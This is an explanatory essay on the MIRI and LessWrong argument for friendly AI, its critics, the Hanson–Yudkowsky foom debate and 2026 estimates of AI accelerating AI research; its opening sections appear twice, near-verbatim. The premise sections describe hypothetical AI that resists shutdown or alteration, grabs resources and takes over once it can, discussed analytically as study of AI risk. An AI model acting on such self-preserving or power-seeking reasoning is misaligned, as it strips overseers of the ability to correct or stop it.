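# The dispute over the LessWrong and MIRI case for friendly AI, and whether its critics answer the real arguments

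## The case for friendly AI and the two complaints about it

Friendly AI is an early name for a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) whose goals are good for people. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity want. The older name is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a machine much smarter than people would probably destroy us unless its makers got its goals right in advance. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, began making this argument around 2000, and a small research institute and a web forum grew up around it.

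For most of the history of the argument for friendly AI, critics have complained that it rests on premises nobody has shown to be true, and defenders have complained that most critics attack a different argument. Both complaints can be right, since a critic can misdescribe an argument that also lacks support.

### Where the case came from

The oldest part of the case for friendly AI dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, suggested that people would eventually build a machine able to raise its own intelligence, and that it would soon overtake them. He called this an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that their institute aimed to prevent such an explosion from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky helped found the institute in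 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

The early work on friendly AI read like an engineering proposal. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. He later replaced it with a chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that he had found no major existing works on the subject to cite. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, probability and AI, where he and others wrote and argued over much of the case.

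Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its academic form, first in papers and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, called the book the most detailed argument for this risk in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, but did not endorse all of it. Many critics who never read LessWrong treat Bostrom's book as the case for friendly AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument for a general audience in a 2025 book.

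### The argument in six premises

Defenders have divided the argument in several ways, including five theses in one statement and four claims in another. Combined, these make six premises.

1. *Superintelligence is possible.* MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) defines intelligence loosely, as a general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across many domains. Brains are physical systems, so a computer can in principle do what they do, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at the best possible design. For example, physics seems to permit a simulated brain that runs thousands of times faster than a living one. At a mere thousand times, a year of thought would take under nine hours. To anyone who expects the secret of intelligence to stay hidden for centuries, MIRI answers that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which left evolution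 little time to add anything very complicated. This premise is mostly empirical. It has a conceptual side too, because a person who thinks that "general intelligence" names a bundle of separate skills will deny that there is one thing for a machine to have more of.

2. *It may arrive quickly.* An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, each round speeding up the next. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) the claim is that a sufficiently smart AI can get large gains from things it can do soon, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing computer time, and can reinvest them. It would reach a very high level before it ran out of such things to do. A program that is good at programming, for example, rewrites itself and is then better at finding the next rewrite. The premise is empirical: everything depends on whether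 each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The date at which the process starts is a separate matter, on which MIRI has grown bolder. In 2015 it expected human-equivalent AI "likely within a century". MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction, contains the statement that its authors would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

3. *Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.* Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated this as the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis can therefore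 stand even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. This is a conceptual premise, and Bostrom makes clear in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility.

4. *Most goals make control and resources useful.* Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals. The standard example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that even this machine would be dangerous without careful design, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the reason: a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. Energy and materials serve most goals in the same way. So does keeping the goal itself, since an agent that stops caring about chess will do less for chess. The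 inference is conceptual when it concerns an ideal planner with aims that reach into the future, though researchers have disputed even its formal versions. Whether real AI systems will be planners of that sort is an empirical question. MIRI thinks they will, and in *The Problem* it equates solving problems over a long horizon with goal-oriented behaviour, for which the machine needs no desires or feelings.

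5. *Human values are hard to specify or instil.* Complexity of value is the claim that no short rule captures what people care about, so that a near miss may lose most of it. MIRI's 2013 statement puts the first half in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object: even an idealised version of human preferences would need a long program. For the second half it imagines aliens who share nearly all our values but get bored much less easily. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience for ever. A plainer example is the instruction to make people happy, which a machine might carry out by turning everyone's pleasure centres up to maximum. That human values are complicated is partly a conceptual point. Whether engineers can get them into a machine all the same is empirical.

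6. *A serious failure may not be correctable.* Suppose, in MIRI's example, that the shortest path a machine can find to a world without cancer runs through experiments on kidnapped people. It would also resist anyone who tried to alter it, because the alteration would slow the work down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising a later essay of Yudkowsky's in *On AGI Ruin*, put the premise in three words: "No second chances." It is empirical, and it requires the machine to win the contest. MIRI granted in 2015 that an AI system would at first have strong reasons to trade with people. The reasons lapse once the machine can get more by taking than by trading, and MIRI called the possibility of so decisive an advantage the most uncertain of its claims, though it still answered "a clear 'yes'".

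MIRI described its five theses of 2013 as concerning "purely factual questions", which blurs a difference that matters in the later disputes. Orthogonality is a conceptual claim that no measurement will settle, whereas the speed of self-improvement is an empirical question that can't be settled by thought experiments about machines that count sand. Orthogonality also shows less than newcomers tend to suppose. It removes one reason for comfort, the idea that a very smart machine must turn out kind, but leaves open how likely an unkind one is. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), noticed how much depends on the words "could be" when Bostrom supposes a machine with overwhelming and unchanging final goals.

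Defenders often argue that a bad outcome is probable, and not merely possible, by counting the goals a superintelligence might have. MIRI argues in *The problem* (2025) that most of these goals would be very bad for us, so our ignorance of the details gives no grounds for optimism. The obvious reply is that developers won't draw an AI at random from the set of possible minds. They will aim at something and test what they get. The premise about instilling values concerns how much their aim helps, and I think the argument depends mostly on that question, which is at least half empirical.

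## The case for friendly AI and the two complaints about it

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and friendly AI is an early name for one whose goals are good for people. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity want. The older name is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a machine much smarter than people would probably destroy us unless its makers got its goals right in advance. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, began making this argument around 2000, and a small research institute and a web forum grew up around it.

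For most of the argument's history, critics have said that it rests on premises nobody has shown to be true, and defenders have said that most critics attack some other argument. Both complaints can be right, since a critic can misdescribe an argument that does lack support.

### Where the case came from

The oldest part of the case dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a clever enough machine could improve its own intelligence and would soon leave people behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that their institute aimed to prevent such an explosion from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had helped found the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

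At first the work read like an engineering proposal. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. He later replaced it with a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection, and asked that links to the old text point to the chapter instead. In the chapter's draft, Yudkowsky (2006) said he had found no major works on the subject to cite. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, probability and AI, where he and others wrote and argued over much of the case.

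Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the argument in academic form, first in papers and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, called the book the most detailed argument for this particular risk but did not endorse all of it. Many critics who never read LessWrong treat Bostrom's book as the case for friendly AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument for a general audience in a 2025 book.

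### The argument in six premises

Defenders have divided the argument in several ways, into five theses in one statement and four claims in another. Together, these contain six distinct premises.

1. *Superintelligence is possible.* MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) defines intelligence loosely, as a general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across many domains. Brains are physical systems, so a computer can in principle do what they do, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at the best possible design. For example, physics seems to permit a simulated brain that runs thousands of times faster than a living one. At a mere thousand times, a year of thought would take under nine hours. To anyone who expects the secret of intelligence to stay hidden for centuries, MIRI answers that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which left evolution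 little time to add anything very complicated. This premise is mostly empirical. It has a conceptual side too, because a person who thinks that "general intelligence" names a bundle of separate skills will deny that there is one thing for a machine to have more of.

2. *It may arrive quickly.* An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, each round speeding up the next. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) the claim is that a sufficiently smart AI can get large gains from things it can do soon, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing computer time, and can reinvest them. It would reach a very high level before it ran out of such things to do. A program that is good at programming, for example, rewrites itself and is then better at finding the next rewrite. The premise is empirical: everything depends on whether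 each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The date at which the process starts is a separate matter, on which MIRI has grown bolder. In 2015 it expected human-equivalent AI "likely within a century". By 2025, in MIRI's *The Problem*, its researchers wrote that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

3. *Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.* Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated this as the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis can therefore stand even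 if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. This is a conceptual premise, and Bostrom makes clear in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility.

4. *Most goals make control and resources useful.* Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals. The standard example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that even this machine would be dangerous without careful design, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the reason: a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. Energy and materials serve most goals in the same way. So does keeping the goal itself, since an agent that stops caring about chess will do less for chess. The inference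 is conceptual when it concerns an ideal planner with aims that reach into the future, though researchers have disputed even its formal versions. Whether real AI systems will be planners of that sort is an empirical question. MIRI thinks they will, and in *The Problem* it equates solving problems over a long horizon with goal-oriented behaviour, for which a machine needs no human-like desires or emotions.

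5. *Human values are hard to specify or instil.* Complexity of value is the claim that no short rule captures what people care about, so that a near miss may lose most of it. MIRI's 2013 statement puts the first half in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object: even an idealised version of human preferences would need a long program. For the second half it imagines aliens who share nearly all our values but get bored much less easily. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience over and over. A plainer example is the instruction to make people happy, which a machine might carry out by turning everyone's pleasure centres up to maximum. That human values are complicated is partly a conceptual point. Whether engineers can get them into a machine all the same is empirical.

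6. *A serious failure may not be correctable.* Suppose, in MIRI's example, that the shortest path a machine can find to a world without cancer runs through experiments on kidnapped people. It would also resist anyone who tried to alter it, because the alteration would slow the work down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising a later essay of Yudkowsky's in *On AGI Ruin*, put the premise in three words: "No second chances." It is empirical, and it requires the machine to win the contest. MIRI granted in 2015 that an AI system would at first have strong reasons to trade with people. The reasons lapse once the machine can get more by taking than by trading. MIRI called the possibility of so decisive an advantage the most uncertain of its claims, though it still expected the answer to be yes.

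MIRI described its five theses of 2013 as concerning "purely factual questions". This blurs a difference that matters in the later disputes, between orthogonality, which can't be settled by measurement, and the speed of self-improvement, which can't be settled by thought experiments about machines that count sand. Orthogonality also proves less than newcomers tend to suppose. It rules out the idea that a very smart machine must turn out kind, but leaves open how likely an unkind one is. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), drew attention to the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that programmers could give a machine overwhelming and stable final goals.

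Defenders often argue that a bad outcome is probable, not just possible, by counting the goals an AI could have. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that most of the goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for us, so our ignorance of the details gives no grounds for optimism. The obvious reply is that developers won't draw an AI at random from the set of possible minds, because they will aim at something and test what they get. The argument therefore depends largely on the premise about instilling values, which concerns how much their aim helps, and that question is at least half empirical.

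### From written goals to trained networks

The version of the argument that most people met first assumed that programmers would write down the machine's goal. "Computers do exactly what you programmed them to do," MIRI wrote in 2015, and the danger was that a machine would literally obey a badly chosen instruction. The research MIRI called for in 2013 fits this picture. Part of it concerned indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for having the AI work out what people would want if they knew and understood more, so that programmers would not have to supply a list of good ideas. Another part concerned how to keep a machine's goal unchanged while the machine rewrote itself, perhaps a billion times.

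Developers build the leading AI systems of the 2020s by adjusting a neural network's vast number of numerical weights until its outputs score well, and nobody writes down whatever goals the resulting network has. The worry is now that a network may behave well wherever its trainers look and pursue something else once conditions change. The older story about a machine that misreads a wish fits this worry badly, since a present-day chatbot can explain quite well what people mean by happiness. Defenders of the newer version accept this. MIRI had already written in 2015 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could figure out our intentions, but that this gave it no reason to carry them out.

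The change from programmed to trained values is less clean than either side sometimes makes it. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft described a path to disaster in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole, and merely believe that the result will be friendly. That is a fair sketch of the argument as it applies to trained systems. He also retold an old, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that failed at classifying photographs of tanks, and used it against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal for AI with learned values. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which rewards shape what a system does, with one particular kind of network. Hibbard's revised design had two layers. People's expressions of agreement would train the system to recognise happiness, and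 recognised happiness would then reward its actions. In outline, this resembles how companies now train chatbots on human ratings. The dispute over trained values is therefore nearly as old as the case for friendly AI, although the best-known texts up to 2015 are mostly about programming.

MIRI's proposed solution has changed more than its account of the problem. In 2013 it wanted a careful project to build a stable self-improving AI before a less careful competitor did. MIRI now calls on its site for superintelligence to be delayed for as long as necessary, and *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* names policymakers as the main audience. According to a footnote quoted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky both think that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. A critic of the 2013 plan and a defender of the present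 one can therefore both cite MIRI accurately while discussing different proposals.

### The charge of speculation

The lazy form of this charge is that the case sounds like science fiction. A careful critic grants that every premise may be true, asks what evidence would show that they are, and mostly finds thought experiments and analogies where one would want measurements.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this at the start. He wrote in 2006 that there are actuarial statistics for asteroids and precise, well-confirmed models for proposed physics disasters, but neither for AI. He concluded that this makes AI catastrophes more worrisome. But missing evidence can only widen the range of outcomes one should expect. Any reason to move the middle of that range towards disaster has to come from the six premises.

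They also don't explain how superhuman AI would be built. In a commentary printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the philosopher Colin Allen objected that Yudkowsky asks readers to flash forward to a time when AI is superhumanly intelligent but gives no clue how it gets there. Allen thinks the route matters because the risks may differ depending on whether superhuman AI grows out of self-driving cars or military robots, and out of explicit reasoning or processes that nobody spelled out. His objection is better than a flat denial of the conclusion because he says what information is missing.

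Critics can also point to the field's record. Open Philanthropy (2016), reviewing past forecasts, quoted a history of the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. In an essay on the future of AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks allowed that human-level machines are possible in principle but put them much further off than other pundits did. The essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* goes further and calls true AI "utterly implausible". These objections mostly concern dates. They have weakened as AI systems have improved, and they never addressed orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

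The charge is strongest when put in numbers. In 2016 a reader of the economist Bryan Caplan's blog gave each of four premises even odds, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about. But a 6% chance of human extinction would still be a reason to worry. The product is also sensitive to modest differences in the inputs. Assigning a 90% chance to each of the six premises above yields 53%, while 70% yields 12% and 50% yields less than 2%. Each figure also has to be the chance of that premise given that the earlier ones hold, a condition that is easy to forget and that tends to raise the product.

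### The charge of non-engagement

Defenders argue that a critic who rejects MIRI's conclusion should be able to say which premise is false or why the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Many critics have not tried. In the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer listed Yudkowsky among smart people who believe "things I find preposterous", next to a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Omohundro recalled audience members at his lectures standing up, red in the face, and screaming over a point about chess robots that his nine-year-old nephew could explain.

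Yudkowsky suggested that even calm critics might miss the argument because people evolved to predict other people, and they reason the same way about things that are nothing like people. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who told subjects stories about a computer called Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still strongly anthropomorphised it when they retold the stories. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was the pulp magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. If challenged, he suggested, the artist might answer that an advanced alien would re-engineer itself to like soft skin. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Defenders see the same mistake whenever a critic says that a smart enough machine would recognise the value of kindness and adopt it.

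This is a plausible explanation of some errors, but it is risky as a general account of disagreement because it lets defenders explain why opponents disagree without answering their arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies the kinds of doubt, draws parallels with scepticism about other sciences, and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. The comparison assumes what is in dispute, since sceptics about an established science deny a body of measurements, and the case for friendly AI had few. The demand that critics engage with the arguments can also become a demand that they do a lot of reading first. When LessWrong readers discussed *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, one of them told a dissenter to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays, to learn the forum's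 standards of reasoning.

Caplan (2016) responded directly to the argument. Yudkowsky had given him four statements and asked which he denied, and Caplan answered each in turn. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted instrumental convergence in one word. He rejected rapid gains in capability. He also rejected the conclusion, arguing that no creature is automatically nice and we do not panic about the others. He said the argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found even that plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose. A commenter pointed out that if instrumental convergence is true, people could easily make a dangerous machine by accident, without a malevolent government.

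In a reply under the post, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, though he had written of a "possibility". He declined to name a year for advanced AI and said that nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it still continued two years after a machine could pass for human in an unrestricted one-hour examination of every ability that an hour can probe. He then asked Caplan to choose among three readings of Caplan's objection.

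Most of the better-known disputes are less tidy, and four questions help in reading them. The first is which version of the argument the critic is attacking, since the argument about a machine that obeys a badly written goal has different weaknesses from the one about a network that learned an unintended goal. The second is which premise, if any, the critic denies. The third is whether the reply addresses that denial, since a reply can be correct and still defend a premise that nobody attacked. The fourth is whether anyone on either side later changed position.

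## Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI would improve itself suddenly, from 2008

The longest early debate over whether superintelligence may arrive quickly took place in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky then shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued over "foom", their name for an intelligence explosion so fast that it might take only weeks or even hours to produce an AI able to take over the world (Haggstrom 2013). Hanson thought that some future invention might make the world economy grow far faster than it does now, but he doubted that a single machine would bring this about by improving itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

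### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, round after round, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, he argued, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

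The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what was coming, and his skilled team used its tools to improve its tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that showing Engelbart modern software would have changed much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate among a large community of builders and users and are mostly unavailable to an isolated project.

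Hanson also listed the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest. Leaked information and shared standards both narrow the gap. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller lead, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. This bears on the premise that a failure may not be correctable, as well as on speed, because an AI project that rivals can copy within months is badly placed to seize control of anything.

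Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He cared most about what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not, since Engelbart's programmers had better tools each year but kept using the same brains.

### A mind with nothing held fixed

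Yudkowsky had given the reasoning behind that answer in a June 2008 post. He treated natural selection and human thought as two optimisation processes, which find rare good designs among vastly many possible ones. For most of history, the designs barely affected the process that found them. Cats evolved, for example, but they did not make natural selection any better at finding designs. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same layout as those of the first farmers. A few designs, such as sexual reproduction and the scientific method, did change the process, and Yudkowsky argued that each began a new epoch. An AI able to rewrite its own code would change every part of the process.

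Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow to explain how self-improvement could accelerate. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. He thought a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain. Above some threshold, he expected the curve to rise sharply.

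One objection is that each further improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human line and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain. He admitted that this was "mere analogic reasoning" and said he had other grounds that he had not yet posted. The whole argument depends on whether improvements get exponentially harder, and a single run of evolution is weak evidence about how hard software research gets.

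Hanson checked Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the process matter most, the greatest accelerations should coincide with them. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, at most two were of the kind the theory ranked second, and none was of the kind it ranked first. The human record is better evidence. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry raised growth rates by similar proportions, although on Yudkowsky's account the first increase should have been far larger than the others. Writing did appear at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

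Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his post, and that he had not been thinking of farming when he wrote it. He then fitted farming into his history, saying that it fed many more people, who could do more thinking between them, and that its surplus supported cities, specialists and eventually writing. Hanson asked why, if such changes had not caused the past speed-ups, anyone should worry that the next one would cause another. The question was fair, because once Yudkowsky weakened the link between his epochs and the recorded accelerations, his history gave little support to a forecast.

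Much of the rest of the debate was about how to make predictions. Someone could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people who drank it, or from knowing what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of prediction, which works even for cases nobody has seen. He later used the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side insists on its own favourite precedents.

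In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson claimed only a weak starting estimate, based on the three great jumps in growth, and denied that he had one true analogy. Such jumps are very rare, each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of other factors had come and gone without causing such a jump, so one more was unlikely to cause one. He preferred concepts that economists had tested on real growth to newly coined ones, at least "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, objects that past averages help correct known biases, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but do not generally limit what can happen. This objection would weaken a confident forecast drawn from three events, but Hanson mostly wanted to show that the burden of proof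 lay with Yudkowsky, and a weak estimate is enough for that.

### How long each doubling takes

Yudkowsky later moved somewhat closer to Hanson's position. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains from the effort it puts into improving itself, so that they could check the curves against history and rule some out. He also treated evolution more carefully, suggesting that the growth of hominid brains is evidence that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns in fitness, presumably because the wiring had improved. This growth does not directly show how intelligence scales with brain size.

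A small model shows what such a curve has to settle. Suppose that each doubling of ability takes *r* times as long as the doubling before it, and that the first takes *T* months. Then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months.

When *r* is below 1, this total never passes *T* / (1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* = 0.8, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and the limit is 12 / 0.2, or 60 months. If *r* = 1.2 instead, the next three take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, and growth continues but keeps slowing.

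| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years | none |
| 1.2 | 62 months | 26 years | none |

Nothing physical doubles for ever, so the model must fail by the 60-month limit. A thousandfold gain before it fails would still be an explosion for most purposes. During the debate Yudkowsky used a case with an even lower *r*, a civilisation of uploaded minds that run on the computers they build. If a computer twice as fast lets its designers think twice as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so *r* is 0.5.

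The length of the first doubling matters too. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which a machine in a basement might take over the world after a weekend. With *r* = 0.8, the process fits into 48 hours only if the first doubling takes less than ten hours. A lower *r* would relax this limit, but foom still requires a short first doubling as well as shrinking ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a similar distinction. In its simplest model, whether improvements compound depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rate at which research gets harder. A more productive starting point can speed up progress without changing whether improvements compound, so fast progress is weak evidence of an explosion. A low *r* also doesn't mean that one project will win, since several firms that learn from each other could all speed up together.

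### Two later objections

In November 2017 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published an essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In its summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that our surroundings currently limit us more than our brains do. Part of this concerns whether intelligence is a single quantity, and the rest concerns speed. In an interview clip in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said it does not usually explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In terms of the model, *r* may start below 1 and rise as the easy gains run out.

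Chollet had accused his opponents of treating intelligence as an almost supernatural power. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked magical in 1517. The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence cannot bring great power. The second comparison, if anything, helps Chollet, because people in 2017 had the same brains as people in 1517 and differed in having five more centuries of accumulated knowledge and equipment.

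Yudkowsky also wrote that self-improvement was only one route to a rapid gain in capability. He pointed out that programs that play the board game Go had recently improved very fast without anything he would call a seed AI, his term for a system designed to improve itself. This made his view less dependent on the mechanism he had defended in 2008, but it did little to answer the bottleneck objection. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won, and few problems outside games allow this.

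David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave the most exact version of the doubt about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person rests on undersupported assumptions about growth, and that the leading philosophical defences don't supply the missing support. Harris, in *Summary*, described the usual reasoning that after one round of self-improvement, the system is better equipped for the next. This is true even when *r* is 1.2. Each round then doubles the system's ability, but the next doubling still takes longer because the remaining problems have got harder faster than the system has got better. A defender has to show that ability grows faster than difficulty for many rounds in succession.

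Economists have since come close to answering Thorstad's objection. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) found that automation can offset the rising difficulty of research, because advances in one field help others and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This replaces a vague assumption with a stated one, as Thorstad's objection requires, but the assumption is a large one because the simulation takes the full automation of software research as given.

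### AI's contribution to AI research by 2026

People can now use data to try to determine whether the feedback is strong enough yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if nobody added any more researchers or computing power. Their central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If making AI algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates on its own. If the rate rises by less than 1%, progress gradually slows, and a rise of exactly 1% gives steady exponential growth. For a constant elasticity *E*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the last, so an *r* of 0.8 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.32, and an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.74.

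Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI adds a second loop, because better algorithms make more capable systems, which can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers.

- The first is the return on research effort, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year.
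- The second is the response of capability to better algorithms. They put it at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests.
- The third is the extra research effort that each point on the index brings. Nobody has measured it well.

The product has to exceed 1, so the third number has to exceed about 0.15, which means each index point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

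Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the return per point has been rising, which would mean that an average over the whole period understates its current value.

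Other figures from the developers are consistent with the survey and have similar weaknesses. Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. A chart from OpenAI, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Neither spending, which is an input, nor lines of code measures progress. Outside the AI companies, technical workers in a 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

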